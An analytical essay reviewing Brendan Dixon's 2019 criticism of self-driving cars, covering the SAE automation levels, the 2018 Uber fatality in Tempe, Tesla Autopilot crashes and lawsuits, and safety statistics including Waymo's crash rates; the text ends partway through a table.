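# Brendan Dixon's criticism of self-driving car promises at Mind Matters

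## Brendan Dixon, his articles and the levels of driving automation

Brendan Dixon is a software architect who wrote a dozen articles in 2019 for Mind Matters News, an online publication about artificial intelligence, arguing that companies and journalists had oversold self-driving cars. By then Tesla, Uber and Waymo (the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet) had all promised driverless taxis. Dixon wrote that nobody had shown the cars to be safe, that they would not arrive for decades, and that technology should make people better drivers instead of replacing them.

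Dixon's background is in general software. According to the biography printed under *News from the Real World of Self-Driving Taxis*, the earliest of the twelve articles, he built an expert system at IBM in the 1980s, a program that applied rules drawn from human specialists to help diagnose software problems. He later worked as a principal engineer and development manager at Microsoft, Amazon and a number of start-ups, mostly on other kinds of software, and kept up his interest in AI. The biography doesn't mention vehicles, and the articles rely on other people's work, such as press reports, crash findings, court documents and letters to regulators. He is therefore an informed outsider whose sources readers can check, but whose predictions carry no special authority.

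He is also a fellow of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, which publishes the site. The Center is part of the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank best known for promoting intelligent design. Mind Matters News' *Walter Bradley* describes the Center's namesake as an engineer, former NASA researcher and proponent of reconciling faith and science. An appeal for donations below Dixon's articles invokes "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", roughly the view that human beings differ in kind from everything else, including machines.

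Dixon turns this into a rule about tools. In *True Believer Loses Faith in Fully Self-Driving Cars*, he wrote, "We use tools to get things done; tools do not use or replace us." The rule still allows many uses of AI. Dixon insisted that he and his colleagues were not Luddites, and he was happy to see software warn a driver or help a doctor find lung cancer. But he expected the field as a whole to disappoint. In *AI Winter is coming*, which Mind Matters News was recommending to readers by February 2019, he argued that about once a decade since the late 1960s, a promising wave of AI had failed on real-world problems and lost its research funding. Someone who holds these views will tend to expect driverless cars to fail, however good their sensors are. That helps explain why Dixon so often moves from saying that a technology does not work yet to saying that it cannot replace us, though it does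 not count against his evidence.

### The levels on one journey

Much of the dispute depends on what "self-driving" means. Engineers and regulators use a scale drawn up by the Society of Automotive Engineers, with levels from 0 to 5. Suppose a woman travels from a suburban house, along a highway, to an office in an old city centre, and heavy rain begins near the end of the trip.

At Level 0, a person does all the driving, though the car may warn them when they drift out of their lane. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, describes how such warnings developed into systems that steer the car back to the middle of the lane. A car that gives continuous help of this kind is at Level 1, where it handles either the speed or the steering but not both. Ordinary cruise control technically qualifies, so Jonathan Bartlett, who wrote many of the other car articles at Mind Matters, joked that his readers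 probably already owned a self-driving car.

At Level 2, the car controls both speed and steering, but the driver has to watch the road the entire time. Tesla's Autopilot works like this. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals for help, for example in rain. That handover worries researchers. For the RAC Foundation's *Taking back control* (2019), a team at the University of Nottingham put 49 people through a simulated commute over five days. The foundation, a British motoring charity, warned that drivers would need support to be ready to take over.

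At Level 4, nobody needs to be ready to take over while the car is operating within its limits. If the car can drive itself only on the highway, she can sleep until the exit and then has to drive the city streets herself. If its territory covers the suburb, the highway and the centre, the car can make the whole trip and needs no steering wheel. If a storm falls outside the conditions the system was designed for, the car has to reach a safe stop on its own, since there may be nobody ready to take over. Level 5 has none of these limits. She can type in any address, in any weather a person could drive in, and go to sleep in the back.

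The machine drives at both Level 4 and Level 5, and the levels differ in where and when it can do so. Two Level 4 vehicles may have little in common, since one might shuttle along a single closed road and the other might cover a large city day and night.

In his May 2019 taxi article, Dixon criticized NHTSA's definition of Level 4, under which a vehicle can perform all driving functions "under certain conditions". He called the phrase a "squishy qualification" and pointed out that a vehicle could satisfy Level 4 on a road with sensors in the ground and no conflicting traffic. His real-world example was Waymo's service around Phoenix, a flat, sunny place with little rain and fairly new streets. Even there, he wrote, Waymo kept a human in every taxi, and a customer had found the human driving by hand during a rainstorm. Waymo was to expand next to southeast Michigan, which Dixon noted is neither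 sunny nor dry.

Dixon was right that the definition of Level 4 sets no minimum territory, so a company can announce Level 4 and have achieved very little. But he gave too little weight to the fact that a Level 4 car has no driver inside its territory, which may be all that matters to a passenger who wants to cross town or someone who drives a taxi for a living. How weak the promise is depends on how large the territory becomes, which can't be determined from the definition. The Waymo cars in Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, an article on driverless cars and their failures in 2026, are Level 4 vehicles.

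Bartlett made a different point about the same two levels, which is easily misattributed to Dixon. In an article that described self-driving vehicles as just around the corner but "on the other side of a vast chasm", Bartlett argued that the step from Level 4 to Level 5 was "multiple orders of magnitude more difficult" than all the other levels combined. Bartlett's byline appears in the reading list under *There is no universal moral machine* (2018). Dixon complained in May that Level 4 itself might amount to less than the public supposed.

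### The articles of 2019

After the taxi article, which said removing the driver was decades away at best, Dixon turned to Tesla. *Autopilot Is NOT Just Another Word for "Asleep at the Wheel"*, also from May, followed a fatal crash in Florida. He agreed with the company that Autopilot could improve safety when used by an attentive driver, but objected that Tesla did not name or sell it as a system for attentive drivers. *The Real Future of Self-Driving Cars Is — Better Human Drivers!*, his most positive title, came next. According to Mind Matters News' summary, it argued that manufacturers were already making ordinary cars safer with warning systems developed for self-driving ones.

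The June article was about Anthony Levandowski, a co-founder of Waymo who had also founded a church devoted to AI. Levandowski's new company was building a system that kept the driver in the vehicle, and Dixon treated this as the loss of faith that his title referred to. *Even Uber didn't believe in Uber's self-driving taxis*, published in July, was about court documents in which an Uber executive called the company's forecasts hypothetical.

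Two shorter pieces date from July or August. *Should Tesla's Autopilot Feature Be Illegal?* drew on a British study of drivers to suggest that perhaps it should, because drivers might ignore Tesla's warnings as they do phone makers' advice against texting at the wheel. *Does a Western Bias Affect Self-Driving Cars?* raised a problem that his other pieces mostly don't discuss. Expectations of drivers vary between cultures, so the cars would have to adapt to different rules, and Dixon thought the rules would very likely have to change to suit the cars.

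In *Are self-driving cars really safer?*, from August, Dixon discussed a former Uber executive's argument that test vehicles were doing worse than human drivers, and concluded that the industry had little data to support its safety claims. *Will Industry Pressure Loosen Self-Driving Car Tests?*, from September, is the most practical article in the series. Waymo had urged NHTSA to remove regulatory barriers to cars without steering wheels or brake pedals. Dixon agreed that the existing tests assumed a human driver and needed changing, but he objected to the replacements the industry proposed. Lyft wanted the regulator to rely mainly on technical documentation. Dixon observed that such documentation describes what the engineers think should happen. Waymo preferred tests on vehicles after their sale and delivery, and Dixon feared that an agency would find it awkward to report faults once buyers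 had paid.

Dixon published three more articles in December. *Would Selling Self-Driving Cars Sooner Save Lives?* responded to writers who wanted imperfect cars on the road quickly. Dixon preferred to spend the money on public transport and other measures with a known effect on deaths. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, the NTSB, the federal crash investigator, called for companies to be required to provide safety information, and Dixon supported this in *Death Spurs Demand for More Oversight of Self-Driving Cars*. The last article, *Expert: We Won't Have Self-Driving Cars For a Decade*, drew on a CNN review of the 2010s and blamed the delay on machine learning, which Dixon called brittle.

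In October 2016, Dixon wrote about the Moral Machine, an MIT website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should hit when it cannot avoid hitting someone. He returned to it in March 2020 with *The "Moral Machine" Is Bad News for AI Ethics*. He argued that laws embody principles that people apply, but machines "have no mind by which to apply the rules", so researchers must train them on millions of examples and hope the training works. He also asked that makers submit their machines to testing and licensing before release, as society already requires of bridge engineers and beauticians.

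### Three claims that need separate answers

Dixon often makes three claims together: that nobody has yet shown self-driving cars to be safe, that they will not arrive soon, and that machines cannot replace human drivers. In the September article he separated the first two, writing that self-driving advocates say the cars are coming soon and will make people safer, and that "we have little evidence for either claim". Elsewhere he tends to shift from one claim to another, though each needs a different kind of proof.

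Dixon's claim about safety concerned the evidence available in 2019, so it could have been correct then and stopped being correct once the cars had driven enough miles. It also put the burden of proof on the companies, which seems reasonable because they want to run heavy vehicles on public streets. His claim about when the cars would arrive is a forecast, which can be tested only by waiting. Either claim could be right while the other is wrong, because a company might launch an unsafe car early or hold back a safe one for years.

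In December 2019, Dixon made two claims that seem to conflict. In the oversight article, he asked whether readers would drive on a freeway full of unvalidated self-driving cars and warned that "we're close" to having one. In his last article of the month, he told readers not to expect self-driving cars any time soon. The claims are probably compatible if the warning is about test vehicles and the forecast is about a finished product that replaces drivers everywhere. But he does not make that distinction, and the case for urgent regulation is stronger the sooner one expects the cars to arrive.

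His claim about replacement is the hardest to pin down. Sometimes it is about current technology. When a poker program beat professionals in 2019, Dixon told Mind Matters News that a technique that searches ahead "to the end of the game" would not help a self-driving car, because almost no real decision has such an end. An engineer could answer that objection with a different technique. At other times he seems to mean something that no engineering could address, as when he closed the 2020 article by saying that machines cannot replace what "we alone possess: minds".

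But a car might do a taxi driver's job without having a mind, much as a lift does the job of a lift operator. Dixon partly conceded this in his July article about Uber, where he allowed that it might be possible, "one day, far off in the mists", to design an automated system safer and more efficient than today's drivers, perhaps with modified roads. In the same article, he called the belief that human technology will surpass its makers nearly self-contradictory. That criticism conflicts with his concession if he meant surpassing people at driving. It may hold if he meant surpassing them as minds, but then it has little bearing on whether anyone will need a driver.

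Dixon also uses "fully autonomous" inconsistently. Sometimes he means Level 5, as in the Autopilot article, where he quotes an old prediction of cars that would handle every situation on the road without any help from the driver. But in June he contrasted "fully autonomous vehicles — aka self-driving cars" with a system that keeps a human at the wheel, which makes Waymo's Level 4 taxis fully autonomous. In September he grouped Levels 4 and 5 together as vehicles in which a human driver is optional.

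This matters most when Dixon quotes others in support of his case. In December he quoted Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, as saying that autonomy "always will have some constraints", and used it to support general caution. Krafcik was conceding that Level 5 might never come, but a car that drives itself within constraints is Level 4, which Waymo was trying to build. The June article has the same ambiguity in its boldest sentence, which gives fully autonomous vehicles "little to no chance" in the coming decades. One driverless taxi in regular service in Phoenix would refute that forecast if it means any car without a driver, but not if it means Level 5.

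## Crash investigations: the Uber death in Tempe and Tesla's Autopilot

Much of Dixon's evidence came from crashes. One involved a self-driving car that Uber was testing, and others involved Teslas with Autopilot switched on. The two technologies differ a good deal, but in each of these cars a person was responsible for watching the road. That makes the crashes awkward evidence for Dixon, whose remedy was to keep people and machines working together.

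### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 p.m., some way from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own driving system hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the fullest account and reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data.

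The radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, and the system classified her as a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, detected an unknown object, and the system predicted that it would stay where it was. At 4.2 seconds the system classified her as a vehicle again, and over the next second and a half the classification switched several times between vehicle and unknown object. At 2.6 seconds it changed to bicycle, and a moment later the system predicted that the bicycle would continue along the lane to the car's left. At 1.5 seconds the classification went back to unknown object, now partly in the car's lane, and the system planned to steer around it. At 1.2 seconds the system classified her as a bicycle directly ahead, and there was no longer room to steer around her.

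The flipping mattered because Uber's software discarded the record of where an object had been each time its label changed. It processed Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, as a series of new objects, either standing still or moving with the traffic. Uber had also not included jaywalking among the goals that the software could assign to a pedestrian. The software could still predict a mid-block crossing from someone's movement, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

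The car could now only brake, but Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for nothing. During the pause, the system would check the hazard or the safety driver would take over, though the car didn't alert her when the pause began. Afterwards, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, and in Tempe it sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

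The Volvo came with factory-installed automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. This feature switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system running, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organization, then tested the system on a closed course with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

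Video from inside the car showed that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact, looked up with about one second left, and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

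Vasquez was not looking at the road. Records showed that her phone had been streaming a television programme for the whole trip. Her lawyers later said that the programme was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging app on another phone.

### The software and the company

The NTSB criticized the software for failing to classify Herzberg or predict her path, and for not braking to lessen the impact when it could no longer avoid the crash. But the investigators expected a system under development to fail, and they directed most of their criticism at Uber's safeguards for such failures.

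Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, so the hazard was no surprise. Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic braking without fully replacing it. In autumn 2017 it had also removed the second employee from each car. Five days before the crash, one of its managers, Robbie Miller, urged it to reverse that decision. In Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022), operators said they found it harder to stay off their phones without a colleague beside them. Uber filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the footage, and it had no safety division.

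The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision and a failure to deal with "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop checking a machine that usually works. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

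The faults in the software were fixable. Uber changed it to keep track of an object's past positions, to allow for jaywalking and to brake without the pause. In a simulation that Uber ran for the investigators, the revised software recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. Uber had a stake in the result, but the Tempe crash is still much better evidence that a company can test a self-driving car recklessly than that a safe one is impossible to build.

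Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide but declined to charge Uber, which left the company's decisions to an agency with no power to punish anyone. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and her lawyer told the judge that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car alone (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). The court gave her three years of supervised probation (Maricopa County Superior Court, *Sentencing Order*, 2023).

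### What Dixon wanted regulators to demand

In his December 2019 Mind Matters News article on oversight, Dixon wrote that neither NHTSA nor any state demanded "even minimal evidence" beyond what companies chose to supply, and he compared this to letting the wolf guard the hen house. He supported the NTSB's recommendation that NHTSA require a safety report from every company testing on public roads and then evaluate it.

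Dixon was right about the federal government. NHTSA had invited companies to submit safety self-assessments, but by late 2019 only 16 had, although 62 companies held permits to test in California alone. NHTSA published no evaluation of the reports it received.

His claim about the states went too far. California required a permit, and in December 2016 it revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company refused to apply for one. Arizona's governor welcomed the same cars within hours. *The Wild, Wild West*, a 2019 law review note by DeArman, called Arizona's attitude laissez-faire. By the time of the crash, the state asked companies testing empty cars for a written safety statement, but it didn't ask for one if a person was inside. In effect, it relied on people like Vasquez to keep the tests safe.

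Pennsylvania's transport department, which Dixon had quoted in his September article, shared his worry about certifying cars from technical documents, because such documents can't confirm that a vehicle works as designed. The Tempe crash supports that worry only in part. A careful reader of an honest description of Uber's software would have learned that it made no allowance for jaywalkers and would pause before braking. But paperwork would not have shown that operators were ignoring the ban on phones.

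The federal standards for finished vehicles would not have caught the problem either. The Volvo met all of them, and Uber broke none by disabling the automatic braking, because none required a car to have it. In December, Dixon himself endorsed a form of paperwork, a report from the company for officials to assess. He could reasonably have wanted paperwork for test programmes and physical tests for finished cars, but he never said what evidence would be enough for either.

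The NTSB can only make recommendations. NHTSA (2020) replied to its recommendations by letter that March. In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 systems such as Autopilot, which replaced voluntary disclosure with a legal duty. But companies report crashes after they happen, and Dixon and the NTSB had asked for evidence before the cars went on the road. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary national programme for reviewing the safety of automated vehicles.

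### The death of Jeremy Banner

Shortly after six in the morning on 1 March 2019, Jeremy Banner, 50, was driving a Tesla Model 3 on a divided highway in Delray Beach, Florida. A truck pulled out of a farm's access road without coming to a full stop and began to cross in front of him at about 11 mph. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports that the Tesla hit the trailer at 69 mph without braking. The trailer sheared off the car's roof, and Banner died. Consumer Reports' *Tesla driver in fatal March crash was using Autopilot, NTSB says* cites preliminary findings that he had switched on Autopilot 10 seconds before the crash and that his hands were off the wheel for the last 8.

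The crash closely resembled one in 2016, as Dixon noted. In both, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck crossing a divided highway in Florida, and neither the car nor the driver braked. The drivers behaved differently, though. Automotive Fleet reported that the driver in 2016 had used Autopilot for 37 of the last 41 minutes, and that the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in total and shown him seven warnings. In 2017, after that crash, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to develop better ways of sensing whether drivers were paying attention.

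Dixon's explanation of the Banner crash holds up less well. He wrote that Autopilot "likely misinterpreted the truck as an overpass". He seems to have taken this from Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, whom he quoted as saying after the 2016 crash that the radar ignored anything resembling an overhead road sign. The NTSB gave a simpler explanation. According to Automotive Fleet's summary, it found that the system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path and could not do so. This finding doesn't rule out the overpass theory, but it doesn't support it either. It also gives Dixon a better argument than a software bug, because Tesla chose to let drivers use Autopilot on roads with cross traffic that the system couldn't handle, and the NTSB criticized the company for that choice.

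He also wrote that the crash showed what happens to "sober, attentive drivers" who trust Autopilot too much. As written, the claim is wrong, because the NTSB found that Banner was inattentive as a result of relying too heavily on the automation. Dixon was contrasting him with drunk drivers whom police had found asleep in their Teslas, so he may have meant only that Banner was an ordinary, responsible man. The error still matters because Dixon had just agreed with Tesla that Autopilot can improve safety when the driver is attentive, and that point is much weaker if the system tends to make attentive drivers inattentive.

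### The name "Autopilot"

The best evidence on Dixon's charge that the name Autopilot misleads is a survey of 2,005 drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. The survey, reported in *Study* (Sumagaysay, 2019), asked drivers which behaviours they thought would be safe while using various Level 2 systems. For Autopilot, 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 percent for Nissan's ProPilot Assist, 27 percent for the BMW and Cadillac systems and 21 percent for Traffic Jam Assist, a name used by Audi and Acura.

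Tesla replied that it gave owners clear guidance and that the survey did not represent people who had used Autopilot. It added that if the institute disliked the name "Autopilot", it presumably disliked "automobile" as well. The point about owners is fair. Few of the respondents had driven a car with any such system, and some may have been remembering news stories about Autopilot. The researchers also accepted that what people believe about a name doesn't predict how they will drive, so the survey shows that the name gives the public the wrong idea but not that it causes crashes.

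Later work suggests that a more modest name would not solve the problem. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports on 29 people who borrowed a Volvo with a system called Pilot Assist for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves and used their phones more often with the system on than off, and were distracted more than 30 percent of the time while using it.

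In a companion study, 14 people who were new to such systems drove a Tesla for a month, covering about 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggering 3,858 warnings to pay attention. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial warnings rose by 26 percent while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64 percent. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore a warning before it escalated. They also looked away from the road more often around the time of the warnings, so the fall in escalated warnings did not mean they were driving better.

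Dixon cited a British study against Autopilot. Mind Matters did not name it in its summary of his article, but it was very probably the Nottingham simulator study of July 2019. Participants spent about 70 percent of their automated driving time looking away from the road on the first day and 80 percent by the fifth. The RAC Foundation reported that many swerved when they took back control, and about half had to look down to check that their feet were on the right pedals. The study shows how badly people resume driving after a break, but its participants were allowed to look away because they were using Level 3 automation. It therefore provides little evidence about whether Autopilot's users obey an instruction to keep watching. The IIHS studies of 2024 would have supported Dixon's case against Autopilot far better.

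Regulators and courts have since moved somewhat closer to his view. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's warnings with a software update, and in April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was sufficient. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of the name Autopilot was misleading. Tesla avoided a threatened halt to its sales in the state, according to a headline that ran alongside Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 reserves certain marketing terms for vehicles that the government has authorized as self-driving, and CCAV's 2025 government consultation, *Automated vehicles*, covered which terms those should be.

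The verdict that Claims Journal reported arose from another Florida crash, in Key Largo in April 2019. George McGee drove his Model S through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending down to look for his dropped phone. He hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot, leading McGee to take his eyes off the road. Clyde & Co's *Latest Verdict Against Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Will Embolden Plaintiffs with Similar Claims* (2025) reported that the jury set compensation at $129 million in August 2025. Tesla's share was a third of that, $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

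Tesla argued that references to Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). But the judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) supported the company, stressing that the jury had held the driver primarily responsible.

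Banner's family fared worse. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court ruled that his estate could not seek punitive damages, as WUWF's *Court shields Tesla from punitive damages* (2025) reported. EVMagz quoted the court as calling Autopilot "state-of-the-art" and holding that Tesla could not be liable for failing to provide technology "that it did not advertise". Dixon's charge has persuaded a jury and a state regulator, but American law has not settled it, since another court did let a jury punish Tesla over Autopilot.

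### Backing up a driver and watching a machine

Dixon's remedy was to pair people with AI systems, which he wrote "do their best work when combined with a human". But Vasquez, Banner and McGee were each using an automated driving system when their cars crashed.

Automatic emergency braking backs up a human driver by braking if the driver misses something. Autopilot and Uber's test car reverse those roles, so the machine drives and a person has to notice when it goes wrong. In Tempe, Uber had switched off the automatic emergency braking and relied on a person to monitor the self-driving system.

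The evidence for automatic braking as a backup is good, within limits. Besides the simulation and the closed-course test of the Tempe crash, the NTSB cited European tests in which a similar Volvo avoided a crossing pedestrian at speeds of up to 37 mph. The brakes may not activate at higher speeds or for some kinds of obstacles. Banner's Tesla had automatic braking, but it never activated. If the backup fails, though, a person who is already driving does not first have to turn their attention back to the road.

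The evidence on how well people watch a machine is much worse. Researchers have found automation complacency in air traffic control, aviation accidents and simulated industrial plants, and the NTSB had linked it to the grounding of a passenger ship. People detect failures less reliably when failures are rare, so the watcher's job gets harder as the machine improves. The NTSB considered the human ability to monitor automation for failures and concluded that "humans are very poor at this task". Better monitoring of the driver may help. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. The IIHS results suggest that drivers will learn to satisfy a cruder system without paying attention.

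In his article on better human drivers, Dixon praised warning systems, which work because the person is still driving. But he also allowed that Autopilot was safe with an attentive driver, which endorsed having a person supervise while the car steers, an arrangement that doesn't work. He never distinguished the two. Without giving up much, he could have supported automatic braking and opposed any system that steers for long stretches while a person looks on.

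Someone could accept all of Dixon's evidence and still disagree with him. In 2013 Google let employees commute in its prototypes on condition that they watched the road. They typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and fell asleep. Wired reported that Google ended the trial within weeks and decided to build cars that would not need a person to watch them.

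## Safety statistics: Dixon's figures and the record of driverless taxis

Crash investigations explain how a driving system fails, but not how often it fails compared with human drivers. Dixon turned to statistics for that comparison, but he had little data in 2019. Waymo has since driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel, so much of what he doubted can now be checked.

### The 94 percent figure

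Supporters of self-driving cars often say that human error causes 94 percent of crashes. The number comes from a NHTSA survey of American crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators identified a "critical reason" for each crash, the last failure in the chain of events before it, and assigned it to a driver in 94 percent of cases. NHTSA warned against reading the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. A driver who skids on an unlit, badly drained bend may have made the last mistake, but the road contributed too.

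Journalists tended to drop that warning. In a December article for Mind Matters News, Dixon quoted a ZDNet article that presented the figure as a forecast that fully autonomous cars could cut deaths by up to 94 percent. He had already responded in his taxi article, writing that humans drive all the cars and roads "are not known to frequently leap up and cause accidents", so the remaining cause is human error.

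He was right that the figure can't support the forecast. When every driver is human, nearly every crash will involve a human mistake, however well people drive. The forecast also assumes that machines would make no mistakes. If they avoided 94 crashes in every 100 but had 40 of a new kind, the reduction would be 54 percent. Machines do fail in new ways. *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) mentions self-driving cars driving into floodwater and through a police operation, and Waymos that froze at intersections during a San Francisco power cut.

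But Dixon's reply doesn't show that people drive well, or that a machine would do no better. A machine won't drive drunk or fall asleep, but finding out whether it is safer than a person requires comparing their crash rates.

His joke about roads is also hard to reconcile with his own advice to spend money on measures known to reduce deaths, because some of the best of those measures change the road. Helsinki and Oslo have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist death, and Zipper reports that local leaders credited lower speed limits and wider pavements, among other things.

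### Disengagements and deaths

In the same December article, Dixon compared the death rate on American roads in 2018, 1.13 per 100 million miles, with the record of one of the best self-driving cars, which had needed a human to intervene every 11,017 miles. He granted that not all of the car's bad choices would have killed someone, but thought the figures were a reason for more caution.

One intervention every 11,017 miles is about 9,080 per 100 million miles. For the car to match human drivers, 1.13 of those situations, or about one in 8,000, would have to be fatal without the intervention. At one in 800, the car on its own would kill people ten times as often as human drivers do, and at one in 80,000, a tenth as often. Dixon did not estimate this proportion, so his two numbers are consistent with a car that is much more dangerous than human drivers or much safer.

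Google had made a partial attempt at an estimate. According to Skeptic, it reported in 2015 that safe operation had required the human to take over 69 times in 424,331 miles. Its simulations suggested that 13 of these incidents would otherwise have ended in contact with another object. That is nearly one in five, but contact includes clipping a traffic cone, and much more would be needed to estimate a death rate.

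Disengagements are a poor measure of safety. A safety driver who takes over at the slightest doubt produces more of them than one who waits, even though waiting is more dangerous. No one counts the human equivalent either, such as when a driver brakes late but avoids a crash.

Dixon added that deaths were already falling under the existing safety rules. Deaths did fall in 2018, but the decline didn't last. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the American rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, with no improvement.

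### Robbie Miller's comparison

Dixon's strongest evidence that the cars were worse than human drivers was an April 2019 study by Robbie Miller, the former Uber manager who had warned the company days before the Tempe crash. Dixon described the study in his August article for Mind Matters News. Miller took his data on human driving from the Strategic Highway Research Program, which had recorded volunteers in cars fitted with cameras and sensors, and his data on test vehicles from California's Department of Motor Vehicles. He concluded that the test vehicles were involved in more injuries per mile than an average motorist with a few years' experience.

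The human data were a good choice, because cameras record minor crashes that drivers never report to the police. The Californian data are harder to use. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) note in *Rise of the machines* that California required a report for property damage of any amount, so the files include many trivial incidents. These would inflate a count of property-damage incidents more than a count of injuries.

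Location could distort both. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where its taxis operate, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. A test fleet in San Francisco would look dangerous compared with drivers from quieter places, even if it drove as well as local drivers.

The test vehicles also had safety drivers, and Miller blamed his result partly on their failure to intervene early enough. His result therefore applies to the test programmes of the time, including their safety drivers, and can't be applied to a finished car with no driver. He accepted that the cars were good at avoiding collisions where they would be at fault, but complained that they were bad at avoiding crashes that other people started and a good driver would have escaped.

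Dixon handled the source carelessly. Miller had published the study on the Medium page of Pronto AI, the driver assistance company that Anthony Levandowski founded after he gave up on driverless cars. Pronto stood to gain if driverless cars looked unsafe. Dixon had written about Levandowski's change of mind two months earlier, but in August he introduced Miller as a former Uber executive, mentioned Pronto only in the credit under a quotation, and did not say what the company sold or who ran it. Pronto's interest doesn't make Miller's numbers wrong, but Dixon should have disclosed it, especially since he accused regulators of parroting "industry marketing literature".

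### How many miles would prove safety

In the August article, Dixon also quoted a 2016 study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show how safe they are, as measured by deaths and injuries.

The simplest case takes a few lines. Call the human death rate r, which at 1.13 per 100 million miles is 0.0000000113 per mile. If deaths occur independently at that rate, the chance of driving N miles without one is e^(−rN). To be 95 percent confident that a fleet with no deaths is safer than human drivers, that chance must be no more than 5 percent:

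e^(−rN) = 0.05, so N = ln(20) / r = 2.996 / 0.0000000113 ≈ 265 million miles

A fleet needs more miles if it has killed someone or is only slightly safer than human drivers. If its true death rate were 20 percent lower than theirs, it would need to drive roughly six billion miles before a difference of that size could be distinguished from chance. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 68 deaths and the fleet about 54.

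The same arithmetic limits what critics can conclude from a few deaths. If a fleet has driven 10 million miles and killed one person, its death rate is almost nine times the human average, yet a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have at least one death over that distance about 11 percent of the time. Dixon quoted RAND to show how little the companies could prove, and then wrote that, if Miller was right, the cars were less safe than humans on the available data. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, since Miller counted injuries, which are common enough to measure over fewer miles. But RAND's argument is as much a reason for caution about evidence against the cars as about evidence for them.

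Kalra and Paddock's abstract, which the security writer Schneier reprinted in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, calls for new ways of demonstrating safety and for regulations that can adapt as the technology does. They did not conclude that companies should keep the cars off the road. They also said that no company could drive enough miles before release to demonstrate safety, and they and Dixon have been proved right. Waymo collected its statistical evidence by carrying passengers on public streets. The company says it reviews each system's safety before release, and it cites another RAND study in which deploying early prevented more harm than waiting. The study's model included early cars that were only slightly safer than people, but Dixon doubted that self-driving cars were safer at all.

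### Waymo's record without a driver

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It publishes its crash rates alongside estimated rates for average human drivers in the same places.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
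| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

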